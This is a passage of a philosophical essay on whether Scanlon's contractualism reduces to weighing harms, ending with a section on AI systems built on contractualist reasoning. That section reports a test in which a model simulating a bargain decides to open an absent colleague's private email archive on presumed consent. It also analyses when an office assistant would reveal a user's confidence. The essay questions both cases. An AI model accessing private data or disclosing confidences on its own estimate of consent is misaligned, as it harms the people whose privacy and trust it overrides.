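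This answers Murphy's objection in Ben's case without appealing to moral legislation. It doesn't help with the decorator, who could spend his life reading diaries he knew to be harmless without making anyone worse off.

If contractualists gave up general principles, they would still compare individuals' objections to an act instead of choosing whatever produces the most well-being, so their theory wouldn't become a form of utilitarianism. But they would lose one of their better replies to critics who think that the harm in each case fully explains why the act is wrong.

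### Grey's organ

Parfit's example of Grey and White raises more difficulty for Scanlon's appeal to general effects. Grey could give White one of his organs, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and give White many more. As Parfit says, most people think the gift would be admirable but not required.

In 1998 Scanlon claimed that you can't reasonably reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Parfit calls this the *Greater Burden Claim* and infers from it that White could reject any principle that lets Grey keep his organ. Scanlon points out that, by the same reasoning, we would have to give up our money, possessions and time whenever someone else would benefit significantly more from them. If contractualism merely endorsed the result of comparing harms, Grey would have to give up the organ, so Scanlon needs to show that contractualism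 does something else.

Scanlon replies that the burdens in his claim were meant to include the effects of living under a principle, not just those of one transfer. Any of us might some day need an organ or have to give one up. A right to demand organs is also less valuable than it looks. Suppose White would gain twenty years from Grey's organ. If a third patient who would gain thirty years from it turned up the following year, White would have to pass it on. Scanlon compares this with Kant's example of a man who wants to borrow money on a false promise to repay it. If everyone were free to make such promises, nobody would lend him anything.

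Rescuing people from ponds is different, because saving one person doesn't require putting another back in the water. The right to be rescued is still worth having when everyone has it. Scanlon therefore thinks that people can reject a principle permitting passers-by to walk on, but not one permitting Grey to keep his organ, although he accepts that others may disagree about the second principle.

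An obvious reply is to amend the principle so that each organ is transferred only once and White keeps what she receives. Scanlon would then have to rely on people's reasons for wanting secure possession of their own bodies and for wanting to decide for themselves whether to give up that security. These reasons are strong, but so is White's reason to want another twenty years of life, and it is no longer obvious that hers is insufficient.

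Murphy would still object to Scanlon's reply, because hardly anyone accepts a principle permitting surgeons to take organs by force. We would all be anxious if people generally accepted one, but Murphy asks how our anxiety in an imaginary world could make it wrong to take an organ in this one. He suggests that Scanlon might instead use his remark in an earlier essay that it isn't unreasonable to refuse to regard one's own body as "on call" for other people. This avoids the imaginary world, but it comes close to simply saying that Grey's organs are his own. Murphy admits that if contractualists can't appeal to the effects of a principle's general acceptance, they will probably need reasons with more moral content, which makes the circularity charge harder to answer.

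Scanlon had Grey's case in mind when he admitted that a moral verdict can be clearer than the reasons meant to support it. He sees that this may cast doubt on contractualism as an account of what we are thinking about when we make such judgments. He describes an alternative view that we are only working out how best to understand standards people already accept. We value the protection these standards give us, so we would like to believe that everyone has reason to accept them. On this view, contractualism would be an attempt to make that belief true by revising our idea of what morality is about.

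We are often more certain of a fact than of its explanation. People knew that willow bark eases pain long before chemists could say why. But contractualism is also supposed to describe moral thinking, and few people weigh secure possession of their organs against the chance of a longer life to become sure that Grey may keep his.

Scanlon's explanation does better if White asks why she should accept Grey's refusal. On his account, the right she wants would have given other people a claim to her own organs while she was healthy. She might understand this and still say she would have taken the risk.

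## Whether contractualist reasons are reasons to produce better outcomes

Scanlon defends Grey's right to keep his organ by describing how people would live under different principles, and he defends promises and privacy in much the same way. This can make contractualism look like a roundabout way to find the principles with the best results. If it is, contractualist reasons are outcome-based, and critics can say that good and bad results alone explain why an act is wrong.

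But consequences can matter in a theory that isn't consequentialist. In *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, a review essay on Scanlon's collected papers, Darwall notes that Rawls also considers consequences when he justifies rights. Darwall thinks a theory is consequentialist only if it rests entirely on the value of outcomes, whereas Scanlon's rests on people's reasons for accepting or rejecting principles.

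We can see whether this makes any practical difference by asking two questions about a reason. The first is whether it adds up across people. If we should prevent a death because it is a bad thing to happen, we presumably have much more reason to prevent five. The second is whether it is ever a reason to do a wrong act to stop other people from doing several. If broken promises are simply bad things to have in the world, it shouldn't matter who breaks them. A utilitarian will normally answer yes to both questions, and a reason looks outcome-based if both answers are yes.

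### Ben's colleagues

The second question arises when Ben can get five other people to keep their promises by breaking his promise to Ann. Suppose the five are colleagues who have promised to help friends on Saturday morning but have decided to go fishing instead, and Ben could talk them out of it only by spending the morning with them. Suppose also that all six promises matter equally to the people who received them.

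If Ben's reason to keep his promise to Ann is that broken promises are bad, he should break it and go to talk to his colleagues, since there will then be one broken promise instead of five. But Ann would hardly accept this as a justification, because she relied on what Ben told her, and his colleagues' plans have nothing to do with that. If she can reject a principle that lets people break their word whenever this would reduce the number of broken promises, Ben would wrong her by going.

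Pettit (2000), in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability*, uses this question to distinguish consequentialists from everyone else. He lists contractualists among those who think each of us should follow a certain pattern of conduct, even if in perverse circumstances this makes the pattern less common. Consequentialists think we should promote the pattern, if necessary by departing from it ourselves. His example is pacifism. The Quakers and Bertrand Russell both opposed the First World War but disagreed about the Second, when someone who wanted as little violence as possible could think that fighting would minimize it.

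Pettit's objection to non-consequentialism starts from the claim that if it is right for Ben to keep his promise, it must be right for anyone in the same circumstances to do so. But calling an act right commits us to having some reason to prefer that it happens. So Ben also has reason to prefer that each of his colleagues keeps his promise, and he could get five of them to do so by breaking his own. If he insists on keeping his own promise because it is his, he seems to be giving himself the special importance that universal principles rule out. Pettit concludes that non-consequentialists have to treat "right" rather like "prudent". Ben can agree that it would be right for a colleague to keep his promise, just as he can agree that it would be prudent for the colleague to see a dentist, but neither fact gives Ben a reason to prefer that the colleague does so.

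Pettit calls this drawback substantial, though not necessarily decisive. A contractualist may not have to accept all of it. Ben can have a good reason to want his colleagues to keep their promises, since otherwise their friends will be left to carry the wardrobes alone. But he can't offer this reason to Ann as a justification if she could reject a principle that accepts it. He isn't giving himself special importance, because Ann has a claim on Ben, each of the other friends has the same claim on one of the colleagues, and the principle would also forbid any of the colleagues to desert his friend in order to improve Ben's behaviour.

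Still, this assumes that Ann's objection is strong enough. The five friends also have personal reasons for wanting Ben to break his promise, and they outnumber her.

### Five swimmers or one

A rising tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and a sixth on another, and a lifeguard has time to reach only one rock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case, from an article by John Taurek, to show how hard it can be for contractualists to account for the number of people affected. A utilitarian can say that five deaths are worse than one. But Scanlon doesn't let people object on behalf of a group, a limit that Parfit calls the *individualist restriction*.

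Each of the five can object that she will drown if the lifeguard goes to the other rock. The sixth swimmer has the same objection to a principle that sends the lifeguard to the five. None of the five can strengthen her objection by pointing out that four others will drown beside her, because their deaths do not happen to *her*. So it seems the lifeguard should toss a coin, since only that gives everyone at least an even chance.

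Some contractualists accept this conclusion, but Scanlon wanted to avoid it. In 1998 he considered a case in which the lifeguard can save either two people on one rock or one person on the other. If she may save whichever rock she likes, she is treating the case just as she would if there were one person on each. One of the two could then complain that their own presence has made no difference.

Michael Otsuka replied in 2000 that this doesn't give either of the two a sufficient reason to reject the principle. Each has a reason to want to be saved, but taken alone it is no stronger than the single person's. Scanlon agrees in his 2025 paper. He now thinks that the complaint about making no difference is a complaint about his method, which compared each person's objection with only the single strongest objection on the other side, and not a further personal reason. He had thought that contractualism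 merely gave the wrong answer about the rocks, but he now thinks his method conflicted with contractualism's basic idea of justifying principles in a way that takes everyone's reasons into account.

### Four against three

Scanlon's revision begins with the ordinary fact that one person's reasons can add up even when they concern different people. A father is deciding whether to stay at work and revise a paper. His wife would like his help with a project, and his daughter would like him to listen to her music practice. Together these may give him enough reason to go home, even if neither would by itself. They add up because both are reasons for him.

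Scanlon applies this to the swimmer who is alone on her rock. To decide whether she can reasonably reject a principle that lets the lifeguard save the five, she has to consider each of their reasons for wanting to live. These add up as reasons for her not to reject the principle. One of them *counterbalances* her own reason, as Scanlon puts it, borrowing from Kamm and Rahul Kumar, and the others remain. So she can't reasonably reject the principle, and the lifeguard may save the five.

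It is harder to show that the lifeguard *must* save the larger group. Suppose A, B and C are on one rock and W, X, Y and Z are on the other. The question is whether W could reject a principle that lets the lifeguard save the three. A's reason balances W's, leaving B's and C's reasons against her. W can't add the reasons of X, Y and Z to her own because they are not her personal reasons, so she seems to be outnumbered even though her group is larger.

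Scanlon solves this by looking more carefully at what would happen if W rejected the principle. A, B and C would die, but X, Y and Z would live, and both facts affect how bad the rejection would be. The reasons of X, Y and Z counterbalance those of A, B and C, so W's own reason is enough to reject the principle. X, Y and Z can each make the same argument. If the lifeguard saves A, B and C, she therefore wrongs four people, each with her own complaint.

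An asymmetry remains. Reasons against rejecting a principle add up, but reasons for rejecting it don't, because whoever rejects it must do so for a reason of her own. Scanlon accepts that the argument may look convoluted, but he thinks it captures the truth that the presence of other people on W's rock makes her reason for wanting to live sufficient without making it stronger.

A utilitarian could say that the argument still counts X, Y and Z, only indirectly. It will always favour the larger group when the harms are equal, just as counting lives would. When they are unequal, Scanlon says we would need some idea of how many smaller harms counterbalance a larger one, and he knows of no satisfactory general account of this. Suppose, for illustration, that ten cases of paralysis counterbalance one death, and that the lifeguard can prevent either one death or eleven cases of paralysis. The eleven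 can't object as a group, but any one of them can point out that the other ten counterbalance the death, so nothing counterbalances her own reason. It is hard to see how the asymmetry could change the verdict here, though it does affect who has a complaint and why.

Contractualist reasons now add up to a considerable extent. This is a real concession to the critics, but it doesn't show that the reasons are outcome-based. Suppose Ben mistakenly promises to drive one friend to Gatwick and three others to Luton at the same time. If nothing else distinguishes the trips, he should probably take the three. Their claims add up, but each friend has a claim on Ben because he made a promise, so his neighbour has no such reason to drive them. Outcome-based reasons also don't always add up. Someone might think an outcome is exactly as bad as the life of the worst-off person in it, however many people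 are that badly off.

In 2008, Scanlon discussed two medical cases in which the number of people saved matters to one decision but not to the other. In the first, a doctor has only enough of a drug to save either one patient or five. She may give it to the five, although the one will die. In the second, she may not withhold the drug from one patient to use his organs to save five others. Either choice would leave one person dead and five alive. Scanlon explains the difference by saying that prospective patients could reasonably reject a principle that lets doctors withhold treatment to obtain organs.

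We can give the same kind of answer about Ben, but it needs some defence now that numbers count. Any of us is more likely to be one of the five friends than to be Ann. If we cared only about our chances of having a promise kept, we might prefer a principle that lets Ben go and talk to his colleagues. But cases in which one person can save five promises by breaking his own are rare, so the principle would seldom help us. It would also make every promise we received depend on how other people were behaving. Someone who wanted Ben's help on Saturday could get it by threatening to break a few promises of her own.

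These seem good reasons to reject the principle, though the answer would be less clear if such cases were very common. Contractualism has no fixed ban on doing one wrong to prevent five. But if people couldn't reasonably reject a principle allowing Ben to go, he wouldn't wrong Ann by going, so he would never have to tell her that he had wronged her to reduce the total number of wrongs.

### The Transmitter Room

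Scanlon's best-known example against adding up benefits concerns Jones, who has an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. The station can spare him an hour of severe pain only by interrupting a football match that a vast number of people are enjoying. In 1998 Scanlon could say that no viewer's objection to the interruption comes close to Jones's objection to the pain, and that no individual enjoys the sum of the viewers' pleasures. This reply is no longer enough once the number of people affected matters, because if some number of viewers could counterbalance Jones, the station should leave him there during a sufficiently popular match.

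Scanlon now says that reasons add up only if they are *relevant* to the decision, an idea he credits to Kamm. Relevance depends on how much is at stake for each person, what the decision is, and how the people are related.

He begins with the viewers' strongest case. The station has led them to expect an uninterrupted match, they may have planned their evening around it, and if the station is a cable company, they may have paid. So the station has obligations to them. But promises have exceptions, and relieving Jones's pain is clearly a good enough reason to disappoint this kind of expectation. The obligations therefore lapse, leaving no claims to add together. It would be surprising if strangers who merely happened to enjoy the match had a claim that counts against Jones when viewers who have paid for it do not.

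This also explains why the number of viewers matters when the station plans routine maintenance. Maintenance doesn't cancel the station's obligations to its viewers, so the station should do the work at four in the morning, when fewer people are watching, and not during the match.

The account fits our judgments well, but a utilitarian can question one step. Relieving Jones is clearly a good enough reason to disappoint any one viewer, but she will ask why it is good enough to disappoint a hundred million, which is the question the example raises. Scanlon seems to need the idea that the station owes something to each viewer separately, so that we can ask whether each obligation still holds. The lifeguard's case is different because W's claim to rescue is as strong as anyone's and remains when we compare it with A's. On this reading, comparing people one by one still helps to decide which reasons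 count, and numbers matter only among those that do.

Scanlon's concession that relevance is "broadly speaking a moral question" comes from this part of his theory. He thinks the concession is harmless if contractualism can itself answer that question, as it does when he treats the viewers' claims as a matter of what promises require. But he allows that contractualism may not always be able to answer it, and that the moral character of relevance makes his theory less explanatory.

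The admission somewhat helps critics who think contractualism is circular. It is much less help to critics who think harm alone makes acts wrong, because they also have to explain why the viewers' disappointment doesn't add up to something worse than an hour of pain. Scanlon points out that a utilitarian could in principle declare some increases in happiness irrelevant, but would have no obvious reason to do so if the aim is to produce as much happiness as possible.

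### The restrictions Parfit drops

Parfit thought that Scanlon had misdiagnosed the utilitarian's mistake about Jones. He argued that utilitarians are right to count numbers but wrong to think that the distribution of benefits and burdens makes no difference.

Parfit illustrates this with Jack, who is 25 and ill. In the first case, Jack will die at 30 unless we treat him, in which case he will live to 70. We could instead treat some other people, who will live to 70 anyway, and give each of them five more years. Scanlon's 1998 view implies that we should treat Jack however many others there are. Parfit thinks this goes too far if the number is enormous, but finds it fairly plausible that we should choose Jack over twenty of them or more. He thinks the reason is that Jack would otherwise be much worse off than they are, not that his benefit is eight times as large.

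In the second case, Jack and all the others will die at 30 if we do nothing. We can give Jack alone another forty years, or give everyone, including Jack, another five. Now nobody starts out worse off than Jack. On the 1998 view, we should still give Jack his forty years, even if a million others would each miss out on five. Parfit says this is clearly false, and that we should choose the five years for everyone even if there are only seven others, or perhaps fewer.

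Parfit concludes that Scanlon should drop the individualist restriction and let each of the others speak on behalf of the group. To protect people like Jack in the first case, Parfit argues, Scanlon should give more weight to the idea that people have stronger grounds for rejecting a principle the worse off they are. He thinks contractualism would still differ clearly from utilitarianism even with these changes.

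Scanlon's 2025 revision might give him the verdict Parfit wants without letting anyone object on behalf of a group. If five extra years are important enough to be relevant when someone else could have forty, then with enough people who want them, their reasons will counterbalance Jack's. Each of these people would still object on her own behalf. Scanlon says his revision is consistent with the individualist restriction, properly understood.

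Parfit also wanted people to be able to reject a principle because it makes outcomes worse. Scanlon rules this out with what Parfit calls the *impersonalist restriction*, but he agrees that bad outcomes give us reasons. He thinks we have reason to prevent the pain of animals, as we do the pain of humans, and that ignoring it is a moral fault even though animals can't accept or reject principles. A man who kicks a stranger therefore seems to ignore at least two reasons. One is the pain he causes, which would also be a reason not to kick a dog, and the other depends on what the stranger could say to him.

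Parfit's larger aim in *On What Matters* (2011) was to show that the best versions of Kant's theory, contractualism and rule consequentialism agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he first claims that the best version of Kant's theory tells everyone to follow the principles that would make things go best, because these are the only ones that everyone could rationally choose as universal laws. He then claims that when only one relevant principle passes this test, nobody's objection to it could be as strong as the strongest objection to each alternative. The principles that nobody could reasonably reject would then be the ones a rule consequentialist recommends.

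The counterexamples are cases in which we can either save one person from a great burden or give small benefits to many people who are much better off. In some of these, the two theories may agree, because a rule consequentialist may also think that the best principles require us to save the one person. In others, the best principles favour the many, and Parfit needs to drop the restrictions. The one person's objection is then as strong as before, but the others can reject any principle that protects her, on the ground that it leaves people with less well-being overall. She can therefore no longer reasonably insist on her own objection.

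The agreement is therefore much less surprising than it sounds, because Scanlon's restriction to personal reasons excluded exactly this result. Parfit adds outcome-based reasons to the theory and uses them to settle the difficult cases. This doesn't show that the reasons Scanlon originally allowed were outcome-based.

Parfit insists that the revised theory would not be consequentialist. He says that someone could still reject a principle that imposes a great burden on her to give many others small benefits, even if there were enough of these benefits to make the outcome better. But if she can reject a principle that produces the better outcome, it is hard to see how the theories always agree. Parfit could answer that once we give enough weight to how badly off she is, the outcome that spares her is the better one. Her objection would then never change the verdict we reach by ranking outcomes,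 and critics could fairly call it redundant.

Contractualists who reject Parfit's argument say that he has given up the main attraction of their theory, which is that it offers a real alternative to consequentialism. They may also suspect that consequentialist sympathies influence some of his judgments about cases. Scanlon adds that a contractualism without the two restrictions would be much more demanding. But Parfit needs to show only that *some* plausible version of contractualism agrees with rule consequentialism, and people who find his judgments about Jack convincing may think he has done so.

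Darwall raises a more direct challenge. Suppose a utilitarian thinks, as Henry Sidgwick did, that it is self-evidently rational to aim at the greatest total happiness. She could accept Scanlon's formula word for word and add that it is unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if it produces a net gain. Darwall doesn't think Scanlon's 1982 article answers this satisfactorily. He replies that contractualism rests on our equal standing to demand justifications from one another. It might be rational for a woman to give up her savings if strangers would gain more happiness than she would lose, but it doesn't follow that they can demand it of her, or that she would be unreasonable to refuse.

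### Redescribing verdicts as rankings of outcomes

Consequentialists can agree with contractualists by accepting all of Scanlon's verdicts and describing them as verdicts about which outcomes are best.

In *Contractualism*, Suikkanen explains how this works. A consequentialist theory needs a set of options, a ranking of their outcomes by value, and a rule that determines which options are right given the ranking. Classical utilitarians rank outcomes by happiness and call the top option right, but other rankings are possible. The important step is to treat the act itself as part of its outcome. If I tell a lie, one result is that someone has told a lie, and we can count that as bad in itself. Someone who thinks people ought to write thank-you notes by hand can say that a world with a handwritten note is better than one with a typed note.

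This isn't enough for Ben's case, because if each broken promise makes the outcome worse, five are worse than one. Suikkanen discusses the same problem for killing. Suppose C will kill five innocent people unless you distract him by killing B. Many people think you shouldn't kill B. To agree with them, the consequentialist has to say that outcomes can be better or worse *relative to* a person. Relative to you, it is worse that you kill one person than that C kills five, although an impartial observer should prefer that you kill one. Similarly, the consequentialist can say that relative to Ben, one promise broken by Ben is worse than five broken by his colleagues.

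With enough moves of this kind, it may be possible to construct a consequentialist counterpart to any plausible moral theory, on which the same acts are right and wrong. Philosophers who defend this claim call it the *extensional equivalence thesis*. If it is true, our second test can't distinguish contractualism from every form of consequentialism, because on some forms Ben should also go and help Ann.

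The philosopher Mark Schroeder objects that we need to know what "good relative to Ben" means. Douglas Portmore answers that an outcome is good relative to someone if it is fitting for that person to value it. So Ben's breaking his promise is worse relative to Ben than five promises broken by others because it is fitting for him to mind it more. But why is it fitting for him to mind it more? The natural answer is that he gave Ann his word and she is counting on him. This is the reason we started with, and the ranking seems to reflect it without explaining it.

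A railway enthusiast who writes down when each train leaves could produce a table that matches the official timetable exactly, but his table doesn't determine when the trains leave. If the company changes a departure, he has to go back to the platform to find out. Similarly, if Ann tells Ben that she no longer needs him, the consequentialist can change the ranking so that staying at home is no longer bad relative to Ben. But the consequentialist would know to do this only because Ann had given up her objection.

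Utilitarian verdicts can also be translated into contractualist terms. Suikkanen argues that contractualism is as flexible as consequentialism, since we can get different verdicts by changing which reasons people may give for rejecting a principle and how strong those reasons are. We get a utilitarian's verdicts if we say that everyone has sufficient reason to reject any principle that produces less than the greatest total well-being. If rewriting Scanlon's verdicts as a ranking of outcomes showed that he was really a consequentialist, then deriving utilitarian verdicts in this way would show that Bentham was really a contractualist. Neither translation seems to show what anyone's reasons are.

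Suikkanen, in *Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism and Scanlon's Contractualism*, suspects that the two theories may only be representing one moral reality in two ways, and he is inclined to accept both. One suggested difference is that consequentialists rank moral codes by their value and contractualists by people's reasons. This difference may disappear if being valuable is just having properties that give people reasons, as Scanlon believes. Suikkanen also notes that Scanlon and the rule consequentialist Brad Hooker both adjust their theories to fit their considered moral convictions. If they share those convictions, their theories will rank moral codes in much the same order.

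Even if value consists in reasons, it matters whose reasons they are. Suikkanen mentions that a rule consequentialist might rank codes by the reasons of an impartial observer, and a contractualist by the reasons of the people who have to live under them. He finds this difference interesting but doubts that it is important enough to separate the two theories. It is, however, the difference we need to answer the redundancy objection. When Ben lets Ann down, an observer might regret that the morning went worse than it could have. Ann can say that he let *her* down, and she could still say so if the morning had gone better overall.

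Suikkanen acknowledges the objection, which he credits to Portmore, that two theories can agree about which acts are wrong but disagree about what makes them wrong. Scanlon makes a similar claim about utilitarianism. Contractualism and utilitarianism may both tell the lifeguard to save the five. The contractualist says that each of the five could reject a principle permitting anything else. For the utilitarian, what matters is the amount of good produced, and it is only a side effect that some people's reasons counterbalance other people's.

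Hooker's own view shows that a theory's verdicts can depend on outcomes even when the reasons it gives for acting do not. He thinks that the right moral code is the one with the best expected consequences, with some priority for the worst off. But he explains why we should follow it by appealing to our wish to be able to justify our actions impartially, rather than to a commitment to produce as much good as possible. Suikkanen finds this almost identical to Scanlon's account of moral motivation. Someone who keeps a promise for this reason is not keeping it to improve the outcome, even though the value of outcomes determines her code's rules about promises.

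Scanlon suggests that something similar might be true of Mill, who thought morality appeals to us partly because we wish to be "in unity with our fellow creatures". One way to seek this unity is to live under principles that produce the greatest total happiness. But if the total is greatest when a few people bear terrible burdens for the rest, those few might wonder in what sense the others are in unity with them.

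## Whether an AI built on contractualist reasoning would only be weighing harms

Scanlon's theory is about how people should treat one another, but some researchers now want AI systems to reason in a similar way. An AI system may have to serve many people whose aims conflict, so somebody has to decide which values it should act on. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling consider two common answers: that a system should do what people intend, and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both give too little guidance when a system deals with several parties, and that both are justified in the wrong way. Their own approach is about treating people's claims fairly.

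A critic of Scanlon might object that an AI built on contractualist reasoning would only be estimating how much each person stands to lose, and that "claims" and "agreement" would just be names for those estimates. The proposals described below don't discuss the redundancy objection, so what follows about redundancy is an inference from the philosophical debate.

### Simulated bargains

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, start from an ideal in which everyone affected by a decision negotiates with full information and unlimited time. This is hardly ever possible, so they want AI systems to approximate the result, using methods that take little time and computation for routine decisions and more demanding methods for unusual, high-stakes ones. A less demanding method is to apply a familiar rule, which they treat as the stored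 result of earlier bargains. A more demanding method, *virtual bargaining*, is to simulate what the people affected would agree to if they could discuss the case.

The main input is an estimate of how much each person would gain compared with having no agreement. Nobody would accept an agreement that left her worse off than having none. One way to pick the best agreement, named after the mathematician John Nash, is to multiply these gains together and choose the agreement with the largest product. Suppose that one agreement gives two people gains of 10 and 1, and another gives them 4 each. A utilitarian prefers the first, because its gains add up to 11 rather than 8. But the products are 10 and 16, so the bargainers choose the second.

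The method therefore differs from both utilitarianism and Scanlon's contractualism. Levine and colleagues mention reasonable rejection as a possible standard but adopt mutual benefit instead. At the pond, this would make a difference because the passer-by gains nothing by wading in. He and the drowning person can't reach a mutually beneficial agreement unless she offers him something, and she might well offer him her house. On Scanlon's view, she doesn't have to offer anything. Bargainers might all agree beforehand to a rule requiring rescue, since any of them could fall in, but they would then be bargaining over a rule rather than the case in front of them.

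Levine and colleagues tried out their idea by instructing existing language models, without further training. They used 130 stories to develop the instructions and tested them on 240 stories in which an AI agent could break a rule. They labelled breaking the rule as correct in 120 "hard" stories, where it would do little harm and benefit everyone involved. They labelled obeying the rule as correct in 120 "easy" stories, where breaking it would do more harm and bring a small benefit to one person. Four models from 2025 (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini) judged the stories under four sets of instructions, which were to give a bare yes or no, to apply obvious rules, to simulate a bargain, and to choose between rules and bargaining before answering.

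All the methods did almost perfectly on the easy stories. On the hard ones, models that applied rules often gave answers that didn't match the labels, while models that simulated a bargain nearly always matched them but wrote the longest answers. Letting the model choose its method gave results in between.

In one hard story, a team member named Chloe is away and can't be reached, and a project will stall unless the assistant retrieves a work email from her private archive. Success would bring the team, including Chloe, $1.2 million in bonuses and two years of job security. DeepSeek R1 refused to open the archive when it answered directly or applied rules. When it simulated a bargain, it decided to open the archive because Chloe would probably consent.

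But the model predicted that Chloe would consent on the grounds that she would keep her job and lose very little privacy. If those facts are enough to justify opening the archive, a critic can repeat Thomson's remark that the reference to agreement can be dropped. The critic can also cite the model's own explanation, which concludes that privacy concerns are "outweighed by the collective good".

A nearly perfect score against the labels is no evidence that a model judges acts by their justifiability rather than their harm. A system that simply added up benefits and subtracted harms would presumably give the labelled answer in both kinds of story, because the hard ones combine small harms with large benefits and the easy ones combine large harms with small benefits. This limitation is not a fault in the experiment, which was meant to compare accuracy with effort.

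### Numbers for privacy and autonomy

Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, stay closer to Scanlon. They haven't yet tested their formal model in an experiment. For each person, the model takes as input a number for how strongly an action promotes or violates a value such as privacy. It drops any reason whose number falls below a threshold and turns the rest into arguments for or against the action. When two people's arguments conflict, the one with the higher number wins.

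In their example, a household assistant knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette and must decide whether to tell another person, perhaps the smoker's partner. The smoker's privacy has a weight of 3. Knowing could help the partner make better-informed choices, and this gain in autonomy has a weight of 2. The assistant therefore keeps the secret, though the privacy argument would fail if the smoker had agreed to the disclosure.

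The assistant doesn't add together the weights of different people's reasons, so it would still keep the secret if ten relatives each had a reason with a weight of 2. In this respect, the reasons differ from outcome-based ones. In practice, designers would typically assign the weights or the assistant would infer them from the context. But if a designer sets them by predicting how upset each person will be, the assistant is still comparing harms, although one pair at a time.

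Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that people could manipulate their weights to win, and that the connection between the weights and reasonable rejection is still informal. Scanlon also requires reasons to be generic, whereas in this system the kinds of value are generic but the weights vary from one individual to another. If the smoker's partner were unusually inquisitive, with a weight of 4, the assistant would reveal the secret. The system also judges one disclosure at a time, so it is closer to act contractualism than to Scanlon's comparison of principles.

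### Nadia's resignation

Suppose an office shares an AI assistant. Nadia wants help planning her finances, so she tells it in confidence that she will resign in June. Her colleague Tom then asks the assistant whether he should take a job elsewhere. He would love to have Nadia's job, so he would be better off if he knew she was leaving.

If the news gets out early, Nadia will lose 6 units of well-being (all the numbers are invented). In one version, Tom would gain 5 from knowing and another colleague, Leila, would gain 4. In a second, only Tom would benefit, but he would gain 8. In a third, Nadia's secret is that she has switched off the alarm on a machine that could kill Tom.

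| How the assistant decides | Tom gains 5 and Leila 4 | Tom alone gains 8 | Tom could die |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adds up gains and losses | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals |
| Compares complaints about this act | Keeps the secret | Reveals | Reveals |
| Compares principles | Keeps the secret | Keeps the secret | Reveals |

An assistant that adds up gains and losses tells Tom and Leila, because their combined gain of 9 is more than Nadia's loss of 6. An assistant that compares each person's complaint keeps quiet, because neither Tom nor Leila would gain as much as Nadia would lose. But if Tom alone would gain 8, his complaint is stronger than Nadia's, and the second assistant would tell him.

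An assistant that compares principles has to consider what it would be like to use an assistant that revealed secrets whenever someone else would gain more than the user would lose. People couldn't safely ask it about their debts, illnesses or job offers. Their need for security gives them a reason to reject that principle, and Tom shares this reason because he uses the assistant too. He would probably give up occasional useful news about a colleague to be able to rely on it himself. But hardly anyone has a comparable reason to want an assistant that would hide a danger to someone's life.

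Virtual bargaining could favor telling Tom even when he alone would gain, by 8 units, and Nadia would lose 6. She wouldn't agree to the disclosure for free, but if Tom paid her the equivalent of 7 units, each of them would come out ahead by 1, and two simulated bargainers might well agree to that. The real Nadia knows nothing about the bargain and nobody pays her, so an assistant that then told Tom would be justifying her loss by a payment she never received.

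One of the stories Levine and colleagues used to develop their instructions raises a similar worry. A stranger offers Hank $1 million to replace a flower in his absent neighbour's flowerbed with a plastic one, and doing so is labelled permissible. The neighbour might well agree in return for a share of the money, but the story includes no such payment.

The instructions for virtual bargaining also tell the model to assume that its answer won't necessarily set a precedent. That makes sense if people can renegotiate every case, but the model can then give little weight to the reason that protected Nadia, which was about what users could rely on in general.

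A designer who favours adding up harms will object that her assistant should also count the later harms of betraying Nadia, since people may find out and stop confiding in it. Defenders of promises answered a similar objection by saying that nobody would discover Ben's single breach. That answer is weaker here, because a single AI model may talk to millions of people and is likely to treat similar secrets similarly. Its decision about Nadia is more like a policy, and an assistant that added up the harms of the whole policy would probably keep her secret.

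This also weakens Murphy's objection that moral philosophers can't enact the principles they recommend. A company can't legislate for everyone, but it can decide how its own assistant will treat secrets, and users can reasonably ask the company to justify that decision to them. General principles therefore seem to fit this case better than Ben's. But both sides can now appeal to the effects of a general policy, which makes it harder to tell them apart. They would still disagree if a policy of passing on confidences saved millions of users a minute a week but caused a few of them to lose their jobs. With enough users, the total benefits would outweigh the harms, but each person who lost her job would have a much stronger objection to the policy than anyone would have to giving it up.

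### What a system says and what moves it

An assistant might explain that it kept Nadia's secret because she could reasonably reject any principle that let it reveal it. We learn from this explanation which reason the assistant cites, but not what its training rewarded or whether it would behave differently if her objection disappeared.

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, show how easily training can affect the moral theory a model professes. They trained versions of a small language model on 1,000 examples each. Half of the examples were ordinary helpful answers, and the other half were answers, revised by another model to fit a written "constitution", to harmful requests. Three of the four constitutions drew on consequentialism, Kantian ethics and virtue ethics, and the fourth, which was not contractualist either, required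 the model to be subordinate to humans.

Some versions were trained on only one kind of harmful request, such as requests for help with harassment, and they also came to endorse general statements that fitted their constitution. For example, the consequentialist version agreed significantly more with consequentialist beliefs than with deontological ones. So a model can learn to profess a general moral theory from a few hundred answers about harassment. But this doesn't show that the theory explains its other answers. A consequentialist and a Kantian would both refuse to help someone rob a shop, and a model could learn to refuse while also learning to talk like either of them.

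Levine and colleagues suggest several ways to train a contractualist system. One is to reward it for accuracy and efficiency. If accuracy means agreeing with labels that track mutual benefit, this training rewards the system for predicting who will benefit, even if its written reasoning is all about agreement. Another is to have AI debaters represent the different people affected and let a human committee accept or reject the bargain they reach. This seems closer to contractualism, though the committee might judge the bargain only by its harms.

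Even if training rewarded a system only for predicting harm, it wouldn't follow that the system could respond only to harm. A child may learn to keep promises because her parents scold her when she doesn't, and as an adult keep them because she gave her word. A system might similarly come to respond to something other than what its developers rewarded, for better or worse.

Developers' stated intentions don't settle the question either. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values the company wants its model Claude to have, generally favours good judgment over strict rules, and most of it sets out factors and priorities for Claude to weigh. Weighing factors doesn't make a system utilitarian, because one of the factors could be that somebody has a good objection to being treated in a certain way. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour might not always live up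 to the constitution, even though the document plays a crucial role in training.

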